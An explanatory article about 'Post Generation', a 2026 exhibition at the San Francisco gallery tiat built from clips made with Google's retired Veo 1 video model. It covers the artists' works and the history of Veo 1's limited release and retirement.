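# "Post Generation": the San Francisco exhibition made from videos by Google's retired Veo 1 model

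## The exhibition, the gallery and the model behind the videos

"Post Generation" is an art exhibition that opened on 8 October 2026 at tiat, a nonprofit gallery in downtown San Francisco. Three artists made new work for it from short videos that Google staff had generated with the company's Veo 1 video model. Google has since shut Veo 1 down and replaced it with Veo 2 and Veo 3. Tina Tarighian, a Google employee, organised the show and gave the artists part of the archive of stored videos.

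Tarighian is a senior creative technologist at Google's Creative Lab in New York, according to the interview *WTF is a Creative Technologist?*, and has held a residency at the New Museum and designed visuals for bands. tiat's founder, Ash Herr, applies the term "creative technologist" to anyone who wants to create with technology, from media artists to product designers.

Of the artists, Haley Mortin knits, Karyn Nakamura is an engineer who works with video and projected light, and Zelia ZZ Tan is a choreographer who performed a ten-minute dance at the opening. Mortin had been turning machine imagery into textiles for some time. According to the Montreal magazine The Main, which spells her first name Hayley, her knitwear brand, Dazy Chains, includes designs based on abstract AI-generated pictures and on CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from bots. At the time of that profile,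 she also worked full time as a user-experience researcher in a tech company's AI division. At least two of the four people behind the show, Tarighian and Mortin, have worked in the AI industry.

The published coverage gives neither a closing date nor an admission price. If "Post Generation" ran as long as tiat's earlier show "time.place", which was open from 20 March to 5 April 2026, it would have closed around 24 October. Secret San Francisco reported that general admission cost $5 when the gallery first opened, almost a year before "Post Generation", but the price may have changed since.

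Nearly everything known about the show comes from one ARTnews report of October 2026. The report was reprinted, and the Ukrainian site bzh.life published a short summary that credits ARTnews. Because both rely on the ARTnews report, they don't independently confirm its details, such as the size of the archive. Nobody appears to have published a review or a visitor's account. Herr has said that tiat lists all its events on the events site Luma, so the gallery probably wrote its own description of the show, but none has been found.

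### Text-to-video models

A text-to-video model is an AI system that produces a short video from a written description, called a prompt. For example, someone can type "horses running across a wet field" and receive a few seconds of video of that scene.

Most such models are diffusion models. To train one, engineers add random noise to real images or videos and adjust the model until it can remove the noise. To make a new clip, the model starts from noise alone and removes it a little at a time, guided by the prompt at each step. Different starting noise leads to a different clip even when the prompt is the same, so the old prompts alone are not enough to recreate the old videos.

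Training produces a model's weights, the very large set of numbers that determine what the model does with a given prompt and a given patch of noise. Nobody can run the model without them. When a model is retired, its maker stops running it for anyone, but may have either stored the weights or deleted them. Outsiders can't tell which, because they can't make new clips in either case. The clips people made before then are ordinary video files and will still play on any computer.

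Google DeepMind, the company's AI research division, announced Veo 1 in May 2024 as simply "Veo", and the number was added later. Veo 2 followed seven months after the announcement, as Meyer reported in *Google DeepMind’s new Veo 2 AI video generator trounces OpenAI’s Sora* (2024). It could produce video at up to 4K resolution, compared with 1080p for the first model. bzh.life describes Veo 1 as an internal tool that later leaked, which is hard to reconcile with the public announcement.

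### The archive

The clips last six seconds at most, and making them involved long waits between attempts. Many look surreal; bzh.life mentions six-legged horses galloping over a wet field and people with extra limbs. This has little to do with resolution, which is the number of pixels in a frame. A finely detailed 1080p frame can still show a horse with six legs.

Researchers made hundreds of thousands of these clips before Google closed the model, according to the same summary. At six seconds each, 100,000 clips would take about a week to watch without a break. The artists did not receive the whole archive, and nobody working on a gallery show is likely to have seen all of it.

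It would help to know how Tarighian chose their portion. If she or the artists went looking for the strangest clips, visitors saw a Veo 1 that failed more often, and more entertainingly, than the model did in ordinary use. A random draw would be better evidence of what it was like to work with. bzh.life says only that she handed over a part, without giving its size or the basis for the choice. It also doesn't say whether the prompts survive alongside the videos. With the prompts, one could tell a mistake from a request: a six-legged horse is an error if the prompt asked for a horse, and a success if somebody at Google asked for a six-legged one. (The first is much likelier, given how the coverage describes the clips.)

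### tiat

The gallery, whose name stands for "the intersection of art and technology", had no premises for its first two and a half years. Herr had moved to San Francisco in 2018 and liked its creative-technology scene, which shrank during the pandemic. In early 2023 she began holding a salon, an evening where people demonstrated their projects. In Luma's *San Francisco*, an interview from April 2026, she says the salon takes place every quarter, each presenter gets five minutes, and the audience doesn't learn the line-up in advance.

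At first anyone could turn up and present, but people used the slot to pitch their startups, so Herr started choosing the projects beforehand. Attendance grew from dozens to as many as 400, according to Gray Area's *Tech ‘counterculture’ thrives in city-funded art gallery* (2026). The salons moved between venues, including Gray Area, an older San Francisco arts organisation, before settling at the Internet Archive, the nonprofit digital library.

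A residency led to tiat's permanent space. The Mozilla Foundation, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, had noticed Herr's posts on social media and proposed the residency for artists. To run it, tiat had to become a formal nonprofit and needed space for the artists. In June 2025 Herr applied to Vacant to Vibrant, which fills empty downtown shops with temporary tenants and subsidises their rent. The nonprofit SF New Deal runs the programme with the city.

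tiat was accepted and took over 151 Powell Street, a 4,900-square-foot shop near Union Square that the Japanese eyewear chain JINS had left in August 2022. Gazetteer SF's *A place for TIAT* describes a main exhibition floor with smaller galleries behind it and a basement with room for studios, where eight artists were to spend the ten-week residency. Some of the eyeglass-themed decor was still up. The team had about a month to get the place ready, for a lease due to expire at the end of January 2026.

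The gallery opened in early November 2025 with work by 23 artists, by Secret San Francisco's count. One piece in that first show, Andy Rappaport's "Not [Text]", came fairly close to the subject of "Post Generation". Visitors listened to gibberish on headphones while an AI image generator made pictures out of it, according to the San Francisco website Broke-Ass Stuart. Other pieces had little to do with AI, such as a booth by Leia Chang, a tiat board member, where visitors typed an answer to a question and got a stranger's answer on receipt paper.

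By June 2026 tiat had put on at least one exhibition a month and almost 250 events in all, including workshops, book clubs and raves. Its ninth exhibition, "If/Then Amen", closed in May with a musician writing code live to produce the sound, in a room with screens arranged in a cross and a robotic arm on a stand. Another show was about "slop", the usual insult for AI-generated material that people churn out in bulk to catch attention. *the Epistemologies of Slop*, the gallery's announcement of the show, treats slop as a general condition of present-day culture. In it, tiat says some works will criticise slop and others will embrace it, and asks whether slop can be art and what comes after it.

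That question applies fairly well to "Post Generation", since most definitions of slop would cover hundreds of thousands of unwanted AI videos. Unlike typical slop, which circulates, these clips mostly sat in storage at Google, as far as anyone has reported.

Some of the people around tiat see their field as separate from the AI business. In a June article by Gray Area, Brandon Tran, a gallery attendant who also makes computational art, called creative technology a "counterculture" to AI and optimisation. He also recalled a stranger asking, in a way he felt was aggressive, whether his art was being used to train AI. Halim Madi, a poet who works with code and has performed at the gallery, said that his critics object to the technology and say little about the work. Neither was talking about "Post Generation", which opened more than three months later. But the gallery already had practice answering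 people who distrust anything with AI in it when it took on a Google employee's show.

tiat runs on very little money. More than 80 volunteers take turns to help, alongside four paid part-time attendants. The income comes from tickets, workshops, residencies, grants and renting out the space, plus a membership at $55 a month. Herr said in June that no big foundation supported the gallery, which is compatible with the Mozilla grant if one reads her as talking about general running costs (Mozilla paid for a particular residency). She wants to pay every artist who exhibits but can do so only when a show has a sponsor, and most have had none. bzh.life mentions no sponsor for "Post Generation" and no fee for the artists. Whether Google contributed anything besides the videos would matter a good deal to how one judges the show's independence.

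The premises are insecure too. Barry Threw, Gray Area's director, has seen similar downtown programmes before. He says property values fall, somebody brings in artists to make the area attractive, values recover, and the artists have to leave because they don't own any part of the buildings. He would prefer a long-term commitment from the city, companies and foundations. Charles Collins, president of the San Francisco Arts Commission, agreed that Vacant to Vibrant is not a long-term answer but thought it was a vital first step.

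So far, tiat has stayed many months past the end of its lease. Tran said in June that the staff were taking things month by month. The gallery was still there on 24 September 2026, when artists were installing a show about "Chinamaxxing", the online fashion for taking up Chinese habits. Herr had given them the theme only three weeks earlier. Wong (2026), in *‘A very Chinese time of life’ for tech and art*, a piece for the local news site Mission Local, places the gallery in the former eyeglass store at Powell and O'Farrell, ten minutes' walk from the headquarters of the AI company Anthropic. "Post Generation" opened two weeks after the 24 September installation, almost certainly in the same rooms.

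## What the organiser and the three artists made and argued

Tarighian's case for the show begins with money. A video model takes up expensive chips for as long as people can use it, and a company with a better model will want those chips for the better one. ARTnews reports her view that old models simply cost too much to keep running. Nobody can generate anything with Veo 1 now, and the public can't see the clips it left behind, so she thought the leftovers could be a gift to artists. (Storing a model costs far less than running it, so the expense explains why Google closed Veo 1 but not why the clips should stay private.)

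Her argument doesn't require the clips to be any good. Someone who gets a bad clip from a current video model can ask for another, but the artists in "Post Generation" had to find a use for a fixed stock of footage that other people had requested, for reasons the artists may never learn. Film-makers have long worked this way. Bruce Conner made *A Movie* (1958) in San Francisco almost entirely out of newsreels, old westerns and other scraps that strangers had shot. On this view, a retired model is more useful to some artists than a working one because they can't use it to try again.

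Tarighian was making internet art before she joined Google, and some of it shows the same interest in technology that barely works. In *WTF is a Creative Technologist?*, she recalls missing an ex-girlfriend she was no longer in contact with and building an email lottery that had a one-in-a-million chance of sending her note. She learned JavaScript from the net artist Jeffrey Alan Scudder, in whose studio she helped build small toys for a collaborative art website. Her first commission from a company was a try-on filter for an underwear brand. She delivered it half-broken and was delighted anyway. The DO Lectures' short biography, *Tina Tarighian*, describes her work as between "demo and spectacle" and mentions "cheeky" interactive websites and projects that dig through algorithmic feeds.

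Her job at Google usually involves new models. She joined Creative Lab in the summer of 2024, within a few months of Veo's announcement. By her account, the team is asked to help people feel something other than dread about a new model. It looks for something meaningful in the technology before the obvious uses become fixed, then makes something people can click, touch or stand in front of at a party. "Post Generation" is a similar exercise with a model that Google has already retired.

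### Mortin's knitted samplers

Mortin's "Soup Is Made of Water (10 Samplers)" (2026) consists of ten black-and-white knitted panels that reproduce the garbled writing in Veo 1's clips. Early image and video models produced such writing whenever a scene called for text, such as a shop sign or a printed page. Some of it was real letters in an order that spelled nothing, and some was marks that only looked like letters from a distance. Unlike real letters, these marks can't be typed, so anyone copying them has to draw or knit them.

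Knitting is a fairly good way to do it. A knitter who wants a picture in two colours usually works from a chart on squared paper, with one square for each stitch, much like the pixels on a screen. *Generative Knitting*, by the design studio Fathom, which tried the technique, says people have widely explored matching pixels to stitches one for one. The match isn't exact, because a knitted stitch is normally wider than it is tall, and letters come out squashed if the chart doesn't allow for that. Black and white also leave no room for grey, so where a video frame has a smudge that might or might not belong to a letter, a person or software has to choose black or white for every stitch. Nobody has reported whether a person or software made those choices for Mortin's panels, or whether she knitted them by hand.

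Her main claim, as bzh.life summarises it, is that visual models perceive text more as a texture than as a system of language. Shuffling the bricks in a photograph of a wall would still leave a believable wall, but shuffling the letters on a shop sign would make it unreadable, even if it looked much the same from far away. A model that treats writing like brick will get the general look of a sign right and the words wrong. Newer models spell much better than Veo 1 did, so the claim is safer when applied to early models than to all of them.

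According to ARTnews, Mortin worked for two years from 2018 as a data annotator. Annotators label images or text so that engineers can train models on them. Her *Dazy Chains* page on the fashion directory Not Just Label says she graduated from McGill University in 2018, which suggests that this was her first job after her degree, or close to it. A computer stores a photograph of a stop sign as a grid of numbers, and an annotator adds the words "stop sign". Someone with Mortin's background therefore has good reason to think of language as something people add to pictures from outside. That doesn't mean she knows how Veo 1 worked. She left annotation about four years before Google announced the model, and there's no sign that any of her labels were used to train it.

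She took up knitting at around the time the annotation work ended. In an interview with Frantz, who was writing for a student fashion site at McGill, she said she learned during the pandemic lockdowns and crocheted in secret during Zoom meetings. She had studied psychology, wanted to protect art as a hobby and didn't at first think of selling anything. (Neither this interview nor the directory page mentions the exhibition, but there are unlikely to be two knitters called Mortin who have worked in AI.)

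The name of her brand, Dazy Chains, already referred to both halves of her life. Daisy-chaining means wiring several devices together in a line so that a signal passes through all of them, and a crocheted garment usually starts with a foundation of chain stitches. Not Just a Label adds that the name refers to the influence of 18th-century garment-making machines on the first computing devices. This is partly right, but the machines were looms, which make cloth rather than clothes. French weavers were controlling looms with perforated paper by the 1720s, and the Jacquard loom, which used punched cards, dates from the first years of the 19th century. Charles Babbage later borrowed its cards for the design of his Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that he never finished.

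Knitters have made things out of a neural network's mistakes before. In 2018 the scientist Janelle Shane trained a network to write knitting patterns, which use a dense code of abbreviations, in a project called SkyKnit. *Knitting Data* describes how members of the craft site Ravelry then knitted them. The mistakes were in the instructions, so if a row called for more stitches than the needle held, the knitter had to work out a correction. Mortin's instructions presumably work, and she wants to keep the mistakes in the picture they produce.

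### How far the comparison with samplers holds

For the samplers, Mortin turned to a part of textile history that has little to do with machines. She compares Veo 1's errors with 18th-century embroidered text. According to bzh.life, women used this embroidery to practise writing and preserve family stories.

Samplers began as a kind of reference book, a strip of linen on which a needlewoman kept patterns she might want again. By the 18th century, in Britain and its American colonies, most samplers were exercises for girls. A typical one has an alphabet or two, a row of numerals, a pious verse, and the girl's name and age. Some list the births, marriages and deaths in a family. Households stitched initials and numbers on their sheets and shirts to keep track of them, so a girl who could do this neatly was more employable as a servant.

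The comparison works quite well for the early stages. A small child may copy the shape of a letter before she knows what it is, and her teacher often chose the verse. Samplers contain errors similar to those in AI-generated signs, such as letters facing the wrong way and words that run out of room. Many old samplers also leave out J or U because people didn't always count them as separate letters, though a modern visitor may think the girl made a mistake. One has to know which alphabet she was copying to judge whether she copied it badly. Veo 1's letter-like shapes don't correspond to any such alphabet, so it is hard even to say what a correct version would be.

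The comparison breaks down over what the practice was for. A girl copying an A was learning to read and use it. The same letter appeared in her Bible and perhaps in her name, and with enough practice she could stitch words that nobody had set her. Veo 1 learned nothing from making clips, even after a hundred thousand of them, because its weights were already fixed. Training is closer to what the girl was doing, since a model's attempts during training do change it. But as far as anyone has said, the clips in the archive came from the finished model. They are more like the marked sheets than the sampler, although the marks on the sheets could be read.

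Samplers also have an author, whereas nobody was trying to say anything with a garbled shop sign in a Veo clip. Even a routine sampler is a little personal, because a particular girl signed it. One in the Victoria and Albert Museum in London is far more so. Elizabeth Parker, a young woman from Sussex, made it in about 1830, somewhat later than the ones Mortin has in mind. It has no alphabet or decoration. In red thread, Parker tells the story of her life, including an employer's cruelty and her thoughts of suicide. She explains near the start that she cannot write, and the text breaks off in the middle of a sentence.

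I think Mortin's comparison is stronger on keeping things than on learning, and Mortin could drop the part about learning without losing much. Families saved samplers because of who had made them and when, not for their wording, and museums now value them as evidence of how girls spent their time. Veo 1's gibberish may also be worth keeping, as evidence of a short period when machines could draw a convincing street but not the words on it. Few people would look for it in a folder of video files. Ten knitted panels on a gallery wall are harder to overlook, and people can view them without the right software.

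### Nakamura's "Labor of Light"

Nakamura is also interested in what finished AI images leave out, but she looks for it in the machinery. In her installation, a beam of light carries the signal of "Quicker 'n a Wink", a 1940 short film about the high-speed photography of Harold Edgerton, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Edgerton used flashes so brief that moving objects did not blur. By firing them in quick succession and running film through the camera at high speed, he could show events in slow motion that were too fast for the eye to register.

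Light can carry a film because an analogue video signal is a voltage that rises and falls very fast. If a lamp's brightness varies with that voltage, a light sensor across the room can turn the changes back into a voltage, sending the picture without a cable. The flicker is far too quick to see, so visitors would see a steady beam and not notice that it was carrying a film.

After the beam, a projector throws a collage of Veo 1 clips onto cloth. The clips emerge from coloured noise, as they do when a diffusion model makes a video, a process its users normally never see. This is probably a demonstration of the process rather than a recording of it, because Nakamura couldn't run Veo 1 and nobody has reported that Google saved the half-finished stages of its clips. She could easily have created roughly the right effect by adding noise to finished videos and playing the result backwards.

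Beneath the cloth are printed research papers that contributed to today's methods of generating images. According to bzh.life, Nakamura wants to show the technological and creative work behind the results users are familiar with. Someone who types a prompt and gets a horse may think it took no effort. In "Labor of Light", that person would have to look past the horse and through the cloth to see the papers, which contain years of other people's mathematics.

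The papers are an incomplete record of that labour, though. Research papers list their authors, but rarely the annotators who labelled the data, and almost never the people who filmed the videos a model learned from. Mortin, whose panels were in the same exhibition, did that sort of annotation for two years. A visitor would need both pieces to see the full range of hidden workers.

The reprint of the ARTnews report dates "Labor of Light" to 2016, which can't be right because Google didn't announce Veo until 2024. The art site Raster also gives Nakamura's birth year as 2001, which would have made her about 15 in 2016. The date is probably a misprint for 2026, when the artists made new work for the show.

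Judging by her earlier pieces, the installation seems to continue her long-running experiments with equipment more than it responds to AI. MIT's *Karyn Nakamura*, a page about her winning the university's 2023 Schnitzer Prize for visual arts, describes a one-hour performance in an abandoned campus pub. She built a video system with 20 screens, mostly from electronic waste she found in MIT's loading docks and dumpsters, and hung glass tanks containing liquids, wires and the insides of old televisions. In "ARE YOU SOFT?" (2022), she altered a home-made video cable while it was carrying a picture. She cut the cable, sent the signal through paper clips and drops of water, hammered the cable into a block of wood and ate it with spaghetti. As she did this, the damage appeared on a monitor and on the wall as red and green streaks across what should have been plain white text.

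The idea behind these pieces is that a machine has one right way to work but many ways to break, and its character shows in how it breaks. In her artist's statement, Nakamura says she resists technology's "designed obfuscation", meaning that manufacturers deliberately make their products hard to see into. Her early work also contained some of the ingredients of "Labor of Light". Her installation "Nothing" used sheets of fabric, eight box fans, four theatre lights and more than 40 cables, MIT reported. By 2022 she had also made a short video with VQGAN, an image-generating network that now seems very old.

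According to Raster, she has since worked in a New York television repair shop that serviced works by Nam June Paik, the pioneer of video art, whose sculptures depend on a kind of screen that manufacturers no longer make. She also worked in visual forensics at a nonprofit, where she evaluated how AI models interpret video evidence. So she knows what it takes to keep obsolete technology running, and she has seen people rely on models whose reasoning they can't inspect.

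This background helps explain why she worries about the pace of AI. She says that the faster new models appear, the harder it becomes to understand how they work and to intervene creatively in making the images, so she often goes back to the flaws of older systems. ARTnews also reports that she likes Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model from 2022, and that she wonders whether this makes her a Luddite.

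Stable Diffusion 1.5 would appeal to an artist because its weights are public and it runs on an ordinary gaming computer. For years people have been retraining it and altering its internals to see what comes out, so one can do to it more or less what Nakamura did to the video cable. The public weights make this possible, not the model's age. Veo 1 is also old by the standards of the field, but she had no access to its internals. She had only its clips, and people outside Google get no more than that from the newest model. Some recent models have public weights and can be altered in the same way as Stable Diffusion 1.5.

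I would therefore separate her worry about access from her worry about understanding. Access to a model depends on whether the company releases the weights, and slower progress wouldn't by itself change that. But understanding a model takes time, because people learn its quirks by using it for months and comparing notes. Veo 2 followed quickly, so even if Google had published everything, artists would have had little time to get to know Veo 1 before attention moved on.

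The historical sense of "Luddite" fits her better than the everyday one, since she obviously doesn't dislike technology. Many of the original Luddites, in the English Midlands in the 1810s, were knitters who knew their machine well. It was the stocking frame, a hand-operated machine for making stockings that had been around for some two hundred years. They smashed frames mainly to fight employers who were using them to cut wages and turn out shoddy goods. A Luddite could therefore like a machine they understood and still resent what others did with machines.

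### Tan's dance

Tan danced with animated avatars at the opening. She had studied how the archive's generated figures move, and her piece dealt with how a digital figure's movement resembles and differs from a living body's.

ARTnews says that she searched the clips by movement as well as by words. Word searches are of limited use to a choreographer, because a description such as "a woman crosses a street" doesn't indicate whether the woman limps, drifts or puts her weight on a leg that isn't there. Finding that requires watching the clips or using software that compares motion. Searching by words requires either text attached to the clips, such as the original prompts, or a program that matches words to pictures, so the archive presumably had one or the other. Her searches also suggest that at least one of the artists was looking for particular things rather than drawing clips at random.

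She already had years of experience with avatars that go wrong. Most of her work uses motion capture, in which sensors or cameras track a dancer's body and a computer transfers the movement to a digital figure. In *Crossing Realities*, Tan (2025) explains that a dancer's spiral may feel natural in the studio but look flat or rigid on screen. She argues that coding a movement always involves filtering and interpreting it. Each piece of software has its own logic for how bodies appear, and she sees her job as deciding what may vary and what should resist translation. She treats delay and glitches as material for choreography and asks, for instance, how a half-second lag changes how someone receives a gesture.

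An earlier experiment, *Sensing Adjacency I*, part of the work behind Tan (2023), shows how physical these problems can be. Tan's avatar tended to sink into the floor. The computer had to calculate how far the figure's crotch was from the ground, and Tan studied how the axis of her own body connected to the animation.

On another occasion she danced at home while her avatar performed outside the oldest theatre in Geneva. She set up several screens to watch the captured data and correct for errors as she went. When avatars came close together, they sometimes passed through each other's bodies, and occasionally one flew out of the virtual space. In *Mocap Experiment*, Tan counts even this drifting of the data as a real experience of dancing together.

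That is a reasonable thing to say about motion capture, because each avatar has a dancer behind it. If an avatar's arm goes through a partner's chest, the arm still follows a real dancer's, and the two dancers can adjust. Nobody's movement was transferred to Veo 1's figures. The model produced the look of a moving person from what it had learned from many videos, so when a third arm appears there is no sensor to recalibrate. In "Post Generation" Tan danced with figures that had no dancer behind them, which was new for her as far as her published writing shows.

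This gives her remarks about presence more weight. "To have a body and be present here is a great honour," she said, in bzh.life's version, while reflecting on how vulnerable a live performer is on stage. ARTnews reports that her interest in what a present body can do includes hesitation. A Veo clip can show a person hesitating, but the pause is the same length and the figure does the same thing afterwards every time the file plays. A dancer who hesitates in front of an audience may not have decided what to do next, and might fall. The audience watches differently because they know this.

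Most choreography is rehearsed, and a dancer's pause on stage is often as planned as anything in a file, but the plan can still fail in the room, and the dancer has to deal with the failure as it happens. Tan has held for some time that this is central to her art. In *Dance X Technology*, in a passage about whether dance has a future at all, Tan (2023) wrote that dance is live and so has to keep transforming itself. Her piece for the show took that further than Mortin's or Nakamura's could, because they made objects that stay in the room after the opening, while she made a ten-minute performance that could be seen live only on 8 October.

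### If Veo 1 came back

We can see how much the four differ by imagining that Google switched Veo 1 back on and let anyone use it.

If Veo 1 were still available, Tarighian's gift would lose most of its point. She values the clips as leftovers that artists can reuse, and part of their appeal is that there won't be any more. Mortin would have an endless supply of garbled writing, so preserving ten panels of it would seem less urgent. Her claim about text and texture would be no more or less true, and she might be able to test it by asking for the same sign a hundred times.

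A box to type prompts into would give Nakamura surprisingly little. She wants people to see the craft behind finished surfaces like that one, and more clips wouldn't expose any more of it. For that, she would need the model's weights, or at least a detailed account from its engineers. Tan would probably be the least affected. She would have more strange movement to respond to with her own body, but her dance doesn't depend on the model being retired. She could make another one with Veo 3, as long as the people it generated still moved oddly enough to be worth responding to.

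## Whether Veo 1 was only an internal model

Google never opened Veo 1 to the general public, but in 2024 it gave some people outside the company access through three products. Veo 1 was therefore not an internal model in the literal sense. The further claim in bzh.life that Veo 1 later leaked seems to have no other source.

### Who could use it in 2024

Google announced the model on 14 May 2024 at I/O, its annual developer conference. The same day, *Introducing VideoFX, plus new features for ImageFX and MusicFX* (Iljic and Yim, 2024) presented VideoFX, an experimental tool that used the model to turn written prompts into clips. It had a storyboard mode for working scene by scene and adding music. Google opened VideoFX as a private preview in the United States, with a waitlist, while it offered its image and music tools in 110 countries.

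Some creators got access to VideoFX that day, according to Engadget's *Google unveils Veo and Imagen 3, its latest AI media creation models*. Google also showed a short promotional film in which the actor and musician Donald Glover and his studio made videos with Veo. So at least a few outsiders had apparently used the model before the public heard of it.

On 18 September, Collins (2024) said in *Empowering YouTube creators with generative AI* that Google would next add Veo to YouTube's Dream Screen, which makes backgrounds for Shorts, YouTube's short vertical videos. A creator would type a prompt and choose one of four still pictures from Imagen 3, Google's image model, and Veo would turn it into a six-second background. Collins also promised standalone six-second clips for 2025. According to TechInformed, Collins said that creators could expect Google to keep refining Veo rather than release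 several new models. Google announced Veo 2 three months later.

YouTube said on 21 November that the backgrounds were available in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Neowin's *YouTube Shorts' Dream Screen now lets you create AI-generated video backgrounds* reproduces the post. PhoneArena's *YouTube Shorts adds AI video backgrounds, thanks to Google's Veo* describes the feature as experimental and open to a limited group of creators in those countries. Neither article gives a version number, but the model was almost certainly Veo 1, because Google didn't announce Veo 2 until 16 December and moved Dream Screen to it only in February 2025.

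The third product was Vertex AI, the cloud platform through which businesses rent Google's AI models. On 3 December, *Veo and Imagen 3* (Barkley, 2024) announced a private preview of Veo there, which companies could join by asking their Google account representative. The snack maker Mondelez and the advertising group WPP were planning to use it. The travel company Agoda was already testing it by animating AI-generated pictures of holiday destinations, and had used Google's models to help make a promotional video.

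Quora went further than any of these, because it was adding Veo to Poe, its app for chatting with AI models. Poe's product lead said in a press announcement that the company was "now enabling millions of users" to make videos, though nobody has published how many Poe users tried Veo. Still, it is hard to call a model internal when another company is offering it to its own customers.

### The reported leak

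bzh.life gives the leak a single clause and no date. It also doesn't explain whether someone released the model's weights, shared access to a working copy or merely passed around some clips.

No other report of a Veo 1 leak has turned up. The video model leak that made the news in 2024 was of OpenAI's Sora, which testers opened to the public that November in protest at the company. MSPoweruser's *Google launches video-generating model Veo for more customers*, a story about Veo's preview on Vertex AI, mentioned the Sora leak in its headline. Nothing connects that leak with bzh.life's claim.

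The lack of reports about a leak makes it very unlikely that Veo 1's weights ever circulated. When the weights of Meta's language model LLaMA leaked in 2023, people were soon running it on their own computers and journalists wrote about it widely. A leaked Google video model would have attracted at least as much attention. A leak of a few clips would be far easier to miss, so the lack of reports is weaker evidence against that.

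Stray clips would also matter less to the show than leaked weights, because they wouldn't let anyone go on making new Veo 1 videos.

### What "internal" could mean

Read most generously, the claim that Veo 1 was only an internal model means that Google never released it to the general public, which is true. VideoFX had a waitlist, and the YouTube feature was an experiment. *Google's video generator comes to more customers* (2024), Creative Collaboration's repost of a TechCrunch article, reports that in December 2024 Barkley wouldn't say when Veo would become generally available on Vertex AI. Veo 1 apparently never did. In Google Cloud's *Vertex AI release notes*, the two names that seem to refer to Veo 1 both contain "preview", whereas Veo 2 and Veo 3 each have a general release as well. But "limited" would be a better word than "internal", since several companies and an unknown number of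 YouTubers had access.

The word may instead refer to an early version that only Google staff used. Barkley told TechCrunch that since the announcement in May, Google's teams had "augmented, hardened, and improved the model" for business customers. So the Veo that Agoda tested in December differed slightly from the one Google's researchers had in the spring. The release notes also list two Veo 1 previews, one with a name ending in 0815, which may be a date in August.

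The long waits between attempts are weak evidence for the same conclusion, since YouTube told its creators that they could make backgrounds "instantly" and Barkley praised Veo's "exceptional speed". Google may have made the model faster before giving customers access. But both descriptions are advertising, and researchers sharing a few busy machines can wait a long time even for a fast model.

The early-version reading is probably closer to what the organiser meant, if "internal" was her word. VideoFX was already open to testers when Tarighian joined Creative Lab, and she would surely have known about it. If staff made most of the clips before 14 May 2024, "internal" fairly describes the model behind the archive, even though it is misleading about Veo 1 as a whole. The dates on the video files could help settle this, but nobody has published them.

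On either reading, some of Veo 1's output presumably survives outside the archive. Creators could use the model to make backgrounds for YouTube Shorts for almost three months, and some of those Shorts are presumably still online. They would be hard to identify. Google puts an invisible watermark, SynthID, into the videos, and people can check for it in Google's Gemini app. But as Digital Camera World's *Nano Banana went viral* describes the check, it shows that a video is AI-generated, which wouldn't be enough to tell Veo 1's videos from Veo 2's.

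### The advertised minute and the six-second clips

When Google announced Veo in May, it said the model could make 1080p videos lasting "beyond a minute". Engadget's *Google's generative AI video model is available in private preview* reports that Google was still saying so in December. But the clips in the archive last six seconds at most, and so did the backgrounds on YouTube.

The TechCrunch article also gives Veo's limit as six seconds, as does The Star's *Google's AI video generator comes to Google Cloud customers* (2024), a story from the news agency Xinhua. These shouldn't count as two independent confirmations, because the Xinhua story shares whole phrases with TechCrunch's text and both date Veo's unveiling to April instead of May. Collins's post is better evidence because it is Google's own.

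The resolution was also lower than the advertised 1080p. Barkley told TechCrunch that customers on Vertex AI could make videos in 720p, which has less than half as many pixels per frame (about 920,000, compared with 2.1 million).

Google doesn't seem to have explained the difference in length. The most likely explanation is that the minute referred to videos made from several clips, such as ten six-second ones. TechCrunch reported that Veo could technically string footage together into longer projects. A common way to do this is to start each new clip from the last frame or frames of the previous one.

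The drawback is that the model may have only the end of the previous piece to work from. If a woman in a red coat walks out of the picture and returns two pieces later, the model may have no record of the coat. Small errors also build up, since each piece starts from an image that is already slightly wrong. GoogleWatchBlog's *Gemin Omni Flash* (2026) says that AI videos extended or assembled like this often had flickering backgrounds and faces that changed as the video went on.

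Making the whole minute in one pass avoids some of these problems, but it takes a lot of computation. At 24 frames a second, a six-second clip has 144 frames and a one-minute clip has 1,440. Many video models divide the frames into patches and compare every patch with every other patch in the clip, which helps them keep a coat the same colour throughout. With ten times as many patches, the model makes a hundred times as many comparisons. Engineers can reduce this work, but a minute still takes far more than ten times as much computation as six seconds unless they give up some of the comparisons.

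Later models make it still less likely that ordinary users could generate a minute of video in one pass with Veo 1. Google Cloud offered customers clips of five to eight seconds with Veo 2, and Google Cloud's *Veo 3* lists options of four, six or eight seconds for the next model. In December 2025 Google added a preview feature to Veo 3.1 for extending a video, which suggests that joining clips was still the practical way to make a long one. Google may well have made longer single shots for demonstrations, where it could use as much computing power as it liked, but the staff who filled the archive seem to have had the same six-second limit as other users.

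### How access ended, and the models since

Google withdrew Veo 1 from one product at a time. Fortune (2024) reported that VideoFX was already running on Veo 2 by 16 December 2024, the day Google announced the new model. Dream Screen switched on 13 February 2025, according to Google's *Veo 2 is coming to Dream Screen on YouTube Shorts* (2025). The standalone clips that Collins had promised arrived with that switch, so YouTubers could make backgrounds with Veo 1 in Dream Screen, but not complete clips.

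Business customers seem to have kept their access much longer. On 3 March 2026, Google announced in its cloud release notes that it was discontinuing video models including "veo-001-preview" and "veo-001-preview-0815", and advised customers to switch to Veo 2 before 2 April. Google Cloud's page about Veo 3 also gave 2 April as the date the preview models would be removed.

If Google kept to its schedule, outside access to Veo 1 ended about six months before "Post Generation" opened. That is later than one would guess from coverage of the show, which makes Veo 1 sound like a leftover from 2024. But the previews may have stopped working long before, and Google may only have been updating its list. Either way, this doesn't conflict much with Tarighian's point about cost, since a preview for a few companies needs far fewer chips than a service for the public.

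Customers who took Google's advice and moved to Veo 2 soon had to move again. On 24 March, before the first deadline had passed, Google told users of Veo 2 and Veo 3 to switch to Veo 3.1 by 30 June. Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs* (2026), a log of changes to Google's developer pages, records that Google shut Veo 2 down on that day. Google had scheduled the original Veo 3 to shut down on the same date. Both models that replaced Veo 1 were therefore due to be gone from Google's cloud service by October.

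Veo 3, announced in May 2025, was the first in the series to generate sound along with the picture. Veo 3.1 followed in October 2025 and is still the current version. Google DeepMind's *Veo 3.1* calls it the company's leading video generation model. In May 2026 Google announced a second line of video models, Gemini Omni, which makes ten-second clips from text, photos or existing videos, and said Omni would replace Veo in the Gemini app.

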